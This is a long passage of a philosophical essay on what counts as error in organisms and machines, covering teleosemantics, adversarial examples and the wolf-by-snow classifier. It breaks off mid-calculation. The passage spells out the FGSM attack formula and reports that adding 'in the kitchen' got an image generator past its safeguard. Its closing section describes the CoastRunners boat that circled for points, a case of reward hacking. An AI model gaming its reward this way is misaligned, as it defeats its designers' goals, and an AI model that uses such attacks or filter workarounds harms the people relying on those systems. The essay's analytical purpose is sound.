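The adding machine and the children's game had designers, so we could judge their outputs by what the designers wanted. Bacteria have no designers, but organs that are working perfectly can lead some of them to swim to their deaths. If that is a mistake, then making a mistake requires neither a designer nor understanding.

### A compass that points to the surface

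Some bacteria that live in water contain chains of tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. The field lines slope, and Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* explains that swimming along them takes the bacteria towards the mud. According to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006), northern bacteria swim north and southern ones swim south, which leads downwards in each hemisphere. In "Misrepresentation" (1986), the philosopher Fred Dretske discussed such bacteria that can't survive in the oxygen-rich water near the surface.

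If someone holds a bar magnet above a northern bacterium, the bacterium follows it upwards and dies. Moving the bacterium to the southern hemisphere also kills it, because swimming north along the field lines there leads to the surface. In both cases its magnetosomes are undamaged and respond to the field normally. Dretske was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seemed to be an example.

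The mistake is harder to define than it looks. Dretske began with natural signs, such as spots on the face as a sign of measles, which Feser (2010) describes as more or less reliable indicators of whatever typically causes them. In Dretske's strict definition, a state R *indicates* a condition C if, given certain background conditions, the probability of C when R occurs is 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* repeats his example of a doorbell, whose ringing indicates that somebody is at the door. If squirrels took to ringing doorbells, the ringing would stop being a sign of a visitor rather than become a false one. Likewise, near a bar magnet the magnetosomes stop indicating where the oxygen is low.

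Looser definitions of information have the same problem. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a person wearing glasses that flip what she sees. At first she reaches left for things on her right. Her visual states still carry as much information about where objects are as anyone else's, so information alone gives no reason to call those states wrong.

Dretske's solution was to appeal to functions. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" is still supposed to show how much fuel there is. If the magnetosomes are supposed to indicate water with little oxygen, they misrepresent the water above as safe when a bar magnet pulls the bacterium upwards. But somebody designed the fuel gauge, and Dretske needed a function that did not depend on anyone's intentions.

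### Proper functions

The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1984) developed the best-known account of such functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts today, because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. A thing's *proper function* is the effect that explains why selection kept things of its kind, so the heart's proper function is to pump blood. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has this function, so it malfunctions. It is "supposed to" pump in the sense that hearts were selected for pumping, which doesn't imply that it has a duty or knows what blood is.

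Millikan extended the account to signals by separating the producer of a signal from its consumer. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. On her account, the slap means danger because diving at a slap helped beavers survive in the past only when there was danger. *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives the same analysis of a monkey's alarm call, whose truth condition depends on how the monkeys that hear it behave. If a falling branch startles a beaver into slapping the water, the signal is false, although no beaver is defective or needs the concept of danger.

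A signal can even be false most of the time. Suppose a beaver loses 1 unit of energy by diving needlessly and 200 by ignoring a real predator. Diving is then the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 200, so beavers do better by diving at every slap even if only one slap in fifty is due to a predator. *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (2014) makes this point about danger signals in general. For selection to favor a trait, it must bring a large enough advantage in some situations, but these need not be the most common ones.

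On Millikan's account, the bacterium does misrepresent. Swimming where the magnetosomes pointed helped its ancestors only when there was less oxygen in that direction, so the magnetosomes signal that there is less oxygen where they point. Near the bar magnet, that signal is false. Millikan does not conclude that bacteria think. DeLancey notes in *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* that Millikan gives six criteria that separate bacteria from human language users.

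Whether a bacterium that follows a bar magnet has made an error still depends on what its magnets are for, which is a question about evolutionary history. In 2006 scientists reported a New England bacterium that swims south when oxygen levels are high, the opposite of what northern bacteria were thought to do. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* reported that the discovery cast doubt on the accepted theory of what the behaviour accomplishes. If that theory is wrong, the bacterium following the bar magnet may not have made an error.

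### Flies or small dark things

Dretske himself came to doubt that the bacterium was a clear case of error. The function of the magnetosomes can be described as indicating water with little oxygen or as indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, since they helped the bacteria find such water by indicating the field's direction. Near a bar magnet they still indicate the local field correctly, so on the second description there is no mistake.

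Dretske tried to remove the ambiguity by requiring that the creature be able to learn. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, such as by smell as well as by sight, there is no fixed list of cues that its internal state could stand for instead. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list is finite after all. The requirement also seemed to rule out error in senses that an animal has from birth. Dretske later dropped it as a general condition on representation, but kept it for representations that explain behaviour.

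The standard example of the problem is a frog that flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. If an experimenter tosses it a lead pellet, whether it has made a mistake depends on whether its visual signal means "food" or "something small, dark and moving". Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine which it means if the two always went together where frogs evolved. Many philosophers reply that selection is a causal process, which favoured hearts for pumping and not for thumping even though the two always go together. This is a good reply about hearts, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because the frog got food by snapping at small, dark, moving things, so both properties played a causal part.

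Millikan holds that the frog's signal means food, since snapping helped frogs only when there was food to catch. Karen Neander holds that it means something small, dark and moving. A frog's visual system can't detect nutrients, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to them. Frogs can still be wrong on Neander's account, but less often. For example, a frog with a damaged brain may snap at the experimenter's hand or its own legs.

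Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu, an imaginary species, sharpens the disagreement. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps them avoid the snorf. On Millikan's account, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf this way, even though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and couldn't recognise one. If someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will run to it. Millikan's account implies that their brain state is then false, while Neander's implies that they have correctly detected red, even though running to it is fatal.

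The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Daniel Dennett and David Papineau see no problem in leaving the content of such simple states indeterminate. That may be acceptable for frogs, but if it is indeterminate whether the frog's state represents food or small dark things, it is also indeterminate whether the frog was wrong about the pellet.

### A creature without a history

Proper functions depend on history, which creates a second difficulty. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. Swampman walks to Davidson's house and talks to his friends, who notice nothing. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so by Millikan's account his heart has no function and his brain states mean nothing. If he says on a dry day that it's raining, he isn't mistaken, because he has no beliefs about the weather.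 *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that Swampman was the most important reason naturalists gave, when asked informally, for not accepting theories of this kind.

Dretske replied by imagining that a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble an exact copy of his old car, a Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. Nobody built the gauge to measure anything, yet people will want to say that it is broken. He suggested that if this intuition is misleading, the intuition about Swampman may be too. Others compare Swampman with a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemical composition. The liquid would not be water, and Swampman's states might likewise resemble beliefs without being beliefs. These replies are easier to accept for the gauge than for a creature that may well have conscious experiences. If it seems to Swampman that he sees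 something red, it is odd to deny that he could be wrong.

Nicholas Shea (2018) makes a concession that fits machines better. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes him as holding that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but acquire it as Swampman learns from feedback and settles into patterns of success and failure. On this view, the functions that matter can come from learning and design as well as evolution.

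A mail filter could, like Swampman, come about by chance. Suppose a bug skips training, and the filter's random starting weights happen to be exactly the ones training would have produced. The filter will block the same messages as a trained one, but at first no selection will have given its scores a meaning. The designers will still judge it as they judge any other filter, because what they want from it does not depend on how it got its weights.

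### Whether error requires caring about the truth

Davidson did not accept that bacteria or frogs could be mistaken in the way people are. In "Rational Animals" (1982) he considered someone who believes there is a coin in his pocket and then finds the pocket empty. His surprise involves recognising that his earlier belief was false, which requires the idea that beliefs can be true or false. Davidson held that a creature incapable of such surprise has no beliefs, and that only creatures with language are capable of it. If he is right, neither a bacterium nor a mail filter can have a false belief.

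Davidson's argument seems to demand too much even of people. A two-year-old who looks for her ball in the wrong box appears to have a false belief, whether or not she has the concept of a false belief. And even if Davidson is right about beliefs, simpler signals could still be false. Millikan can agree that no beaver has the concept of error and still say that the slap caused by a branch was a false alarm.

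In "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), John Haugeland accepted that biological functions can explain malfunction, but denied that they can explain how a creature that works properly still gets something wrong. This objection is serious if a signal means whatever a healthy detector responds to. It is less serious for Millikan, because on her account a signal's consumers determine what it means. The beaver that slapped at the branch therefore gave a false signal even though it was healthy.

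Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". Years later, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith developed a similar thought into a distinction between reckoning, the calculation that present computers do, and judgment. Someone who judges that a bridge is safe is committed to the bridge actually being safe, and treats a crack in it as a reason to reconsider. The mail filter has no stake in whether Maria gets her appointment notice, so by Smith's standard it made no judgment about the notice and therefore did not misjudge it.

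One reply is that the dispute is only about a word, though more is at stake if representation is meant to explain behaviour. *Radicalizing Enactivism?* asks whether the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who deny that anything simpler than language involves genuine representation, would mind if cognitive scientists spoke of "schmepresentations" instead. The question is fair, since both sides can agree on every fact about the beaver and the branch. But de Sá Pereira agrees with Tyler Burge that Dretske's programme trivialises the concept of representation by applying it to bacteria. The bacterium dies because its magnets follow the field and the field now leads upwards, and it isn't clear what is gained by adding that it misrepresented the oxygen. By contrast, a squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many different routes, and without mentioning the feeder's location one would need a separate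 explanation for each.

There are also many possible cases between a bacterium and Davidson's believer. A comment on the LessWrong post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp Part I* proposes testing whether someone has correctly identified a horse "by their own lights" by looking at what they go on to predict, such as how the animal will react to a carrot. A system that made such predictions and checked them could detect some of its own errors without having the concept of truth or caring about truth. The mail filter can't do even this. The training code compared its scores with the log, and nothing has compared them since training ended.

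### Training as selection

A trained network has the kind of history that Swampman lacks. In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z results from X being there and X is there because it does Z. The filter's weight for the word "confirm" meets both conditions because it lowers the loss and has its present value for that reason.

Training differs from natural selection in that it usually adjusts a single set of weights and nothing reproduces, whereas natural selection works on a population whose members reproduce at different rates. Justin Garson has argued that in brains, keeping some things and losing others is enough for selection, even without copying, and his argument could apply to training too. A lower loss also does the filter no good, whereas food is good for a frog. Wright later added that an effect must be a "virtue" to give a thing its function, which in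 living things means that the effect is adaptive. It is hard to say what would count as a virtue for a filter, except what its makers or users want from it.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the training of language models, the systems behind chatbots, does satisfy the demand for selection, and that these models also meet the conditions of other theories of representation. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. A second program, called a probe, used the network's activations (its temporary internal states while it processes a game) to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. A probe might find information that the network does not use, so researchers also edit the activations and check whether the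 network's moves change accordingly. If they do, and the network makes an illegal move because an activation marks a black square as white, there is a good case for calling that activation false. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, also concludes that representations drive some of the behaviour of language models, but he rejects Shea's close tie between correct representation and success. A person who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will get lost every time, but the failure comes from how the person uses the map. If this is right, a network can produce a bad output even when nothing inside it is false.

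Landau and Keren are more doubtful. Some researchers have found that the internal states of different large networks become more alike as the networks grow, and have inferred that the networks are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that this similarity does not show what any state represents, just as the frog's response to flies does not show whether its signal means food. They cite a 2026 study in which much of the similarity disappeared after a correction for chance correlations, which become more common in larger networks. They do not think that the lack of an evolutionary history rules out representation, but they want evidence of how the rest of a network uses a state, which is Millikan's question about consumers.

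In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) separates the meaning of a model's words from the content of its internal states. He finds it implausible that language models are sources of mental content, but argues that their sentences are meaningful on Millikan's theory because they belong to a language that already existed. A model's sentence could then be false even if none of its internal states were false.

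Even if everyone accepts that training is a form of selection, these theories differ on whether the high score for Maria's notice was an error. If a high score means that the recipient will report the message, as a theory like Millikan's suggests, the score was a false alarm, because Maria did not report it. If it means only that the message has certain features, as Neander's approach suggests, the score was correct, because the notice contained a link and the word "confirm". Neither theory implies that a high score means Maria did not want the message, which is what the designers cared about.

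### When training rewards the wrong thing

Suppose many people mistake their bank's genuine fraud warnings for scams and report them. A filter trained on these reports will learn to block the warnings. This defeats the designers' intention, since the customers would want the warnings if they knew they were genuine. But by the standard of selection, the filter has made no error. Its weights have their current values because giving the warnings a high score repeatedly lowered the loss. The high score is also a true signal on both readings, since the messages have the relevant features and the recipients would have reported them.

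The same holds whenever a system scores well on its training objective by doing something its designers did not want. Training selects for whatever behaviour raised the score, so repeating that behaviour cannot be a malfunction. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network, SmartCredit, that learned to match the credit scores human assessors gave in millions of past cases. If the assessors always scored people from one district too low, SmartCredit would learn to do so too, and by this standard its unfair scores would be correct.

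*Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (Mendelovici, 2012) raises a similar worry about people. Nothing in the world may have the colours we seem to see, in which case our colour experiences are all wrong in the same way. Mendelovici argues that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for this, and considers it a major objection to them. The beavers' false alarms answer this only in part. They show that selection can favour a signal that is usually false, but the slap means danger because the danger was sometimes real. SmartCredit's training, however, never rewarded a fair score for the people in that district.

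Some philosophers of biology hold that recent selection determines a thing's function, which explains why penguins' flippers are no longer for flying. This might make the designers' goals relevant to a system's function, because designers also select. If the team keeps discarding filters that block fraud warnings, the remaining filters survive partly because they deliver those warnings, and one that blocked them would malfunction. But this second round of selection can favour only what the team's tests detect. If nobody thought to test warnings from a small bank, a filter that blocks them will survive as well as one that delivers them.

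A more direct reply is that a filter is an artefact, and artefacts get their functions from what people intend. Millikan's own theory allows for this. According to *Millikan’s teleosemantic machinery*, a screwdriver acquires a derived proper function from the intention of someone who uses it to drive a particular screw into a particular piece of wood. The reply also explains, as selection alone cannot, why early flying machines were for flying even though they never left the ground. In the same way, the filter is for stopping unwanted mail, and it fails at this when it blocks a fraud warning, whatever its training rewarded.

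This seems right about the filter as a whole, but the function now depends on whose intention counts. In the screwdriver example, the user's intention counts, and the users of SmartCredit are the bank's staff, who may care more about avoiding bad loans than about being fair to applicants. The reply also does little to explain the filter's parts, since nobody intended anything for the weight on "confirm". A weight isn't there to help the filter do its job in the way a gear is there to help a clock keep time, because a clockmaker chose the gear for that purpose, whereas training set the weight to whatever lowered the loss. When the filter blocks a fraud warning, it fails to do what its makers built it for, even though the weight is doing what training kept it for.

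Someone who agrees with Haugeland or Smith can accept all this and add that the filter doesn't care about the mail and only gets its standard from people who do. That is true, but the filter can still fail by that standard. A car's starter motor also gets its function from its makers, and when its teeth wear down, the motor fails even if nobody made a mistake. The filter's failure with the fraud warnings has a different cause. No part of the filter has deteriorated, and the designers would have to change what they train it on to stop it from failing again.

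## An image classifier that recognises wolves by snow

A trained system can give the right output by using a rule its designers would reject if they knew about it. In a much-cited example, a program distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the photograph.

### The husky on the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately made this classifier bad. They hand-picked twenty photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, then trained a simple statistical model on them. On sixty further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

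To test whether people would notice that the model relied on snow, the researchers showed ten photographs and the model's answers to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. The model got eight right, but it called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, the method the paper introduced. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes how LIME removes words from a text and puts them back, recording how the classifier's probabilities change. On a photograph, it does the same with patches of the image.

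Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample was small, as the researchers acknowledge, and no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change.

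*LIMEtree* (2020) questions LIME's evidence about the snow. LIME hides part of an image by painting over it. Snow painted over in its own average colour still looks like snow, so the result depends on the colour chosen. But *LIMEtree* tested a different classifier on the husky photograph. The sixty further photographs are better evidence of what the original model did.

The same problem can arise by accident. Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94.0 per cent of test posts from the same collection, but on only 57.3 per cent of web pages on the same subjects. The posts contained clues, such as authors' names, that did not help elsewhere. After someone removed many of these clues by hand, accuracy fell to 88.6 per cent on the posts but rose to 69.0 per cent on the web pages, so anyone choosing by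 accuracy on the posts would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

### Right answers by the wrong rule

When the model labels a wolf on snow "wolf", the output matches the recorded label and is what anyone would want, but something still seems wrong. A program that adds when it should multiply also gives the right answer for 2 and 2. We call the program faulty because the same instruction gives 5 instead of 6 for 2 and 3. Likewise, one can say that the model's rule is faulty and that this answer is correct by luck.

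In *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025) hold that an error has occurred even when the classifier's answer is right. They call this an *error of justification*.

This seems too strict as a general rule, because relying on the background is often sensible. Birdwatchers use the season and the place to identify a bird they can barely see. If wolves visited a valley only in winter and huskies only in summer, snow would be an excellent clue. A ranger who only wanted to count wolves might have no complaint, but a zoologist who wanted to know how wolves differ from huskies would object. Whether relying on snow is an error therefore depends on what people want the classifier for, and the same is true of whether an output is an error.

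The researchers who trained the classifier chose the snowy backgrounds deliberately, though Buda and colleagues describe them as an accident of the training data. The researchers wanted a classifier that relied on snow, so it worked as intended even when it called the husky a wolf, much like Turing's imagined machine that gets its sums wrong on purpose. The classifier's answer was an error only when judged against the task the students thought it was for.

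### A panda labelled "gibbon"

People can see the snow if they look for it, but they can't always see what changed a classifier's answer. An *adversarial example* is an input altered, usually very slightly, to make a classifier get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda in this way. The network they tested, GoogLeNet, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). It labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence, although the two look the same to a person.

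The method turns training around. Training keeps the pictures fixed and shifts the weights to lower the loss. Here the weights stay fixed, and the attacker shifts the numbers that make up the picture in order to raise the loss. The change to the picture is

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

where *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label, θ the weights and *J* the loss. For each number in the picture, ∇ₓ*J* gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the step. For the panda, ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

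Such small steps matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each number in a picture by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 150,528 numbers. If an attacker moves every number by 0.007 in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. Under the usual conversion from totals to probabilities, that is enough to raise a probability from 1 per cent to over 99 per cent. Random steps of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though more complicated, behave enough like this simple sum to have the same weakness.

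They also tried adding altered pictures to the training data. On handwritten digits, this cut one type of network's error rate on such pictures from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but the retrained network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4 per cent.

The answer "gibbon" is an error by both the label and the designers' intention. The training objective provides little basis for judging it, because the objective is an average over training pictures that included nothing like this one. Goodfellow and colleagues add that the response is unreasonable because a change too small for the image file to record cannot distinguish a panda from a gibbon. They concluded that such classifiers had not learned the concepts behind the labels, and compared them to a Potemkin village, a convincing front with nothing behind it.

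### Patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) reported an experiment that complicates this conclusion. They altered each picture in a training set imperceptibly until a trained network assigned it a different label, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog, and then recorded that label as the correct one. The resulting training set looked mislabelled to any human. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

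In one version they chose each new label at random. In another they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so every dog might be labelled "cat". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on two standard image collections.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
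| Altered pictures, same new label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy. A network that had learned from the visible animals in the last version would have done worse, because it would have called real dogs cats. The new networks must have learned from the imperceptible alterations, and what they learned also held for real photographs of cats.

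Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns *non-robust features*. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and non-robust if a small change to the picture can remove or reverse that correlation. Training rewards any useful feature, and the loss gives no preference to a tail or a pair of ears, so a network that relies on invisible patterns is doing what its objective favours.

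The new networks did benefit indirectly from correct labels, since a network trained on those labels produced the alterations. But this information could reach them almost entirely through changes that people can't see. Ilyas and colleagues accept that a little information about visible features may also have leaked through, and that some adversarial examples have other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that the patterns are less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as on pictures without labels, and so look more like shortcuts for one style of training.

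Labelling the panda a gibbon is still an error, even if the patterns are real. Similarly, snow may be a reliable sign of wolves in one collection of photographs, but adding snow behind a husky does not make it a wolf. The experiment does change the explanation of the error, because the network may have responded correctly to a pattern that usually accompanies gibbons, which the attacker added to a picture of a panda.

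### Lens flares

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that these patterns may be *artefacts*, meaning distortions introduced by an instrument, rather than random noise or real features of the things in the picture. A lens flare is the streak of light that appears in a photograph when a lens points towards the sun. It carries information about where the sun was, but there was no streak in the sky. A lens in good order produces flares, so the camera isn't malfunctioning, but anyone who takes the streak for a real beam of light is mistaken. A network's processing might similarly produce patterns that help to predict labels but mislead anyone who takes them for properties of gibbons.

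Buckner leaves open whether the patterns are artefacts. A network might detect something real that people cannot, just as some birds see colours that people cannot. He suggests finding out which design choices produce a pattern, whether very different methods also find it, and whether acting on the pattern changes the thing it is supposed to be a feature of. He adds that what counts as an artefact depends on people's purposes. For example, the director J.J. Abrams wanted the lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film, so they were part of the picture.

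He also argues that there is usually no truth about what an adversarial image "really" depicts, because someone made it just so that people and machines would classify it differently. This is plausible for the meaningless patterns that some attacks generate from scratch, but much less so for the panda image, because it began as a photograph of a panda and an invisible change did not change its subject.

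### Explanations in 2025 and 2026

Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted. They propose that the cause is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units, so the features overlap. An attacker can then change one feature a great deal by slightly changing many that overlap with it. In small artificial networks, more overlap made attacks more effective, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, using an indirect measure. They suggest that superposition also explains the relabelling experiment, because the alterations would carry mixtures of individually useful features.

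In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with over 90 per cent confidence. They estimated the set's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which its images vary. The dimension was about 10 for photographs of one class in CIFAR-10, but about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the network's own set. The set labelled "cat" therefore fills nearly all of the space of possible images, including many that look like static, and any photograph of a dog lies very close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets resisted attacks better, though even the most resistant fell far short of human vision. This correlation fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

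If they are right, a small change to almost any photograph can expose a gap between the ideal and revealed specifications, so the gibbon was not an isolated accident. Ordinary tests miss this gap. One network in the study labelled 94.78 per cent of normal test photographs correctly, but attacks made it fail on every one. Twelve years after the panda, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes the weakness as systematic and widespread.

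### Sample, engine and model

The taxonomy of miscomputation for ordinary software traces faults to a specification settled before the code was written. Primiero, who helped devise it, revises it with Buda and Manganini for learned systems. They divide a learned system into the *training sample*, the *training engine* and the *learned model*. For the snow classifier, the sample is the twenty labelled photographs, the engine is the program that adjusts the weights, and the model is the finished weights together with the formula that uses them.

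The engine is ordinary software, and its programmers can say in advance what it should do. But the model has no *functional specification*, meaning a prior statement of what it should compute, because its function comes from running the engine on the sample. Buda and colleagues conclude that one should always judge the model together with the sample and engine that produced it.

This is right about where the model's function comes from, but there is still a standard for judging the model. A company that trains a classifier to tell wolves from huskies has that purpose in mind before training starts, and people can compare the model's outputs with it. They don't have a written rule to compare with the weights step by step.

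*Errors of design* arise in the sample or the engine when choices are inconsistent or incomplete. For instance, the mail filter's loss uses −ln *p* and −ln(1 − *p*), which make sense only if *p* is between 0 and 1. If programmers combine this loss with a final layer that can output 3, the second formula becomes −ln(−2), which is not a real number. An omission can also be an error of design, as when programmers forget to set how many examples the engine processes at a time and the software uses an unsuitable default.

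*Errors of prediction* are mismatches between the model's output and the true label, and Buda and colleagues count adversarial examples among them. Errors of justification are also faults of the learned model. Buda and colleagues illustrate the difference with a face classifier trained on men with masculine features and women with feminine ones. If it labels a man with feminine features "female", it makes an error of prediction, though that label fits its training data. If it labels him "male", the answer is right but hard to justify from those data.

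These categories sort errors by where they appear, which may differ from where they originate. A model that labels a husky on snow a wolf makes a prediction error, but if its makers had wanted a good classifier, their choice of training photographs would be at fault.

### Whether some errors are inevitable

Buda and colleagues say that no learned system can avoid errors of prediction. One of their reasons is the *Bayes error*, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve even if it used the true probabilities. Suppose a program's only information about each photograph is whether it contains snow, and a hundred photographs divide as follows.

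| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves | 40 | 10 |
| Huskies | 5 | 45 |

The best rule is to answer "wolf" if there is snow and "husky" if not. It mislabels 10 wolves and 5 huskies, an error rate of 15 per cent. Always giving the same answer would mislabel 50 animals, and reversing the best rule would mislabel 85. No better algorithm or larger sample can reduce the error rate below 15 per cent, so these errors are like the false conclusions that Turing expected even from a good method of induction.

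More information could reduce the Bayes error, which is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. If the program also received the shape of the animal's muzzle, the minimum error rate might fall to 2 per cent. Mistaking the panda for a gibbon was not an unavoidable error of this kind, since a person can recognise the panda in the same picture.

Their other argument relies on the No Free Lunch theorem. As they state it, all classification algorithms do equally well on new inputs when one averages over all possible datasets. They infer that a model that does well on some inputs will inevitably do worse on others. (They cite a 1997 paper by Wolpert and Macready about optimisation, though a similar theorem holds for classification.)

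A small example shows why the inference fails. Three new photographs, each of a wolf or a husky, have eight possible sets of true labels. Suppose a program answers "wolf, wolf, husky". It gets all three right in one case, two right in three cases, one right in three and none right in one. That makes 12 correct labels out of 24, and any other set of answers would also score 12. So, averaged over all eight cases, no program does better than guessing. But the photographs have only one set of true labels, and if that set is "wolf, wolf, husky", the program has made no errors.

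The theorem gives equal weight to every possible labelling, including those in which the labels have nothing to do with the pictures. This is like treating quaddition and all its variants as being as likely as addition. The theorem shows that examples give no reason to prefer one algorithm over another without some assumption about which patterns to expect. This does not mean that a model must fail on its actual task. For example, a program that learns to tell odd numbers from even ones by the last digit can be right every time.

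Whether errors are inevitable matters because developers can use the claim as an excuse. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996, including developers' habit of avoiding responsibility by treating bugs as unavoidable. A classifier may be bound to make some errors, but a company whose training photographs showed wolves only in snow could have collected others.

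### Users' standards

An error can grow as it passes from one part of a system to the next, which Buda and colleagues call a miscomputation chain. Suppose 20% of the wolves in a region stand on bare ground, but only 5% of those in the training sample do. The model may then learn to ignore wolves on bare ground altogether. The chain also includes the people who use the system and the instructions they give it.

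Buda and colleagues tested this with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written requests. Requests for a person holding a spoon or a fork produced realistic pictures of varied people. "A person holding a knife" produced male cartoon characters, one of them a tomato, holding wooden spoons. The researchers suspect that an automatic safeguard against violent or biased images caused this. When they added "in the kitchen", the generator produced realistic pictures of people holding knives.

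They use such cases to define two kinds of miscomputation. An *implementation miscomputation* occurs when part of the system carries out the designers' intention badly. An *instruction miscomputation* occurs when the output conflicts with what the user asked for or knows. The cartoon characters count as both. A system is fully correct only if it satisfies everyone involved, including its users.

Users can also change the standard. In 2000 Tatsuo Horiuchi, a Japanese pensioner, began to make paintings with the drawing tools in Excel, a spreadsheet program. Microsoft had not planned for this use, but later improved the tools and promoted painting with them. In the same year, Onel de Guzman used a scripting feature of Windows, meant for automating routine tasks, to spread the ILOVEYOU virus as an email attachment. Microsoft then updated its mail program, Outlook, to block such attachments. Buda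 and colleagues hold that an unforeseen use becomes a miscomputation only when the specification explicitly forbids it. This works well for the paintings, but it implies that the first computers to spread the virus did not miscompute, although Microsoft and the computers' owners would surely have forbidden the spreading if asked.

Their account also does not settle what happens when the standards conflict. If someone asks an image generator for a picture that its designers have decided to block, refusing follows the designers' intention but goes against the user's instruction, and producing the picture does the reverse. Neither output is fully correct, and the designers still have to decide which one the system should give.

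## A racing boat that circles for points: the wrong reward

Designers can be clear about what they want and still train a system on something else. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI, an AI company, were testing reinforcement learning on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the goal, as most people understand it, as finishing the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and trained a system to raise it.

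The trained boat turned in a large circle in an isolated lagoon instead of finishing the race. It knocked over the same three targets again and again, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

### Why training favours the loop

Circling can earn a boat more points than finishing the race, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that finishing takes 120 seconds, earns 10,000 points once and ends the run. Circling in the lagoon earns 300 points every 10 seconds, and a run lasts at most 600 seconds. A boat that circles for the whole run completes 60 circles and earns 18,000 points.

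Early in training the boat steers more or less at random, so it sometimes ends up in the lagoon. Say that its weights make it circle in a fraction *q* of its runs and race in the rest. Its average reward is then

10,000 × (1 − *q*) + 18,000 × *q* = 10,000 + 8,000*q*

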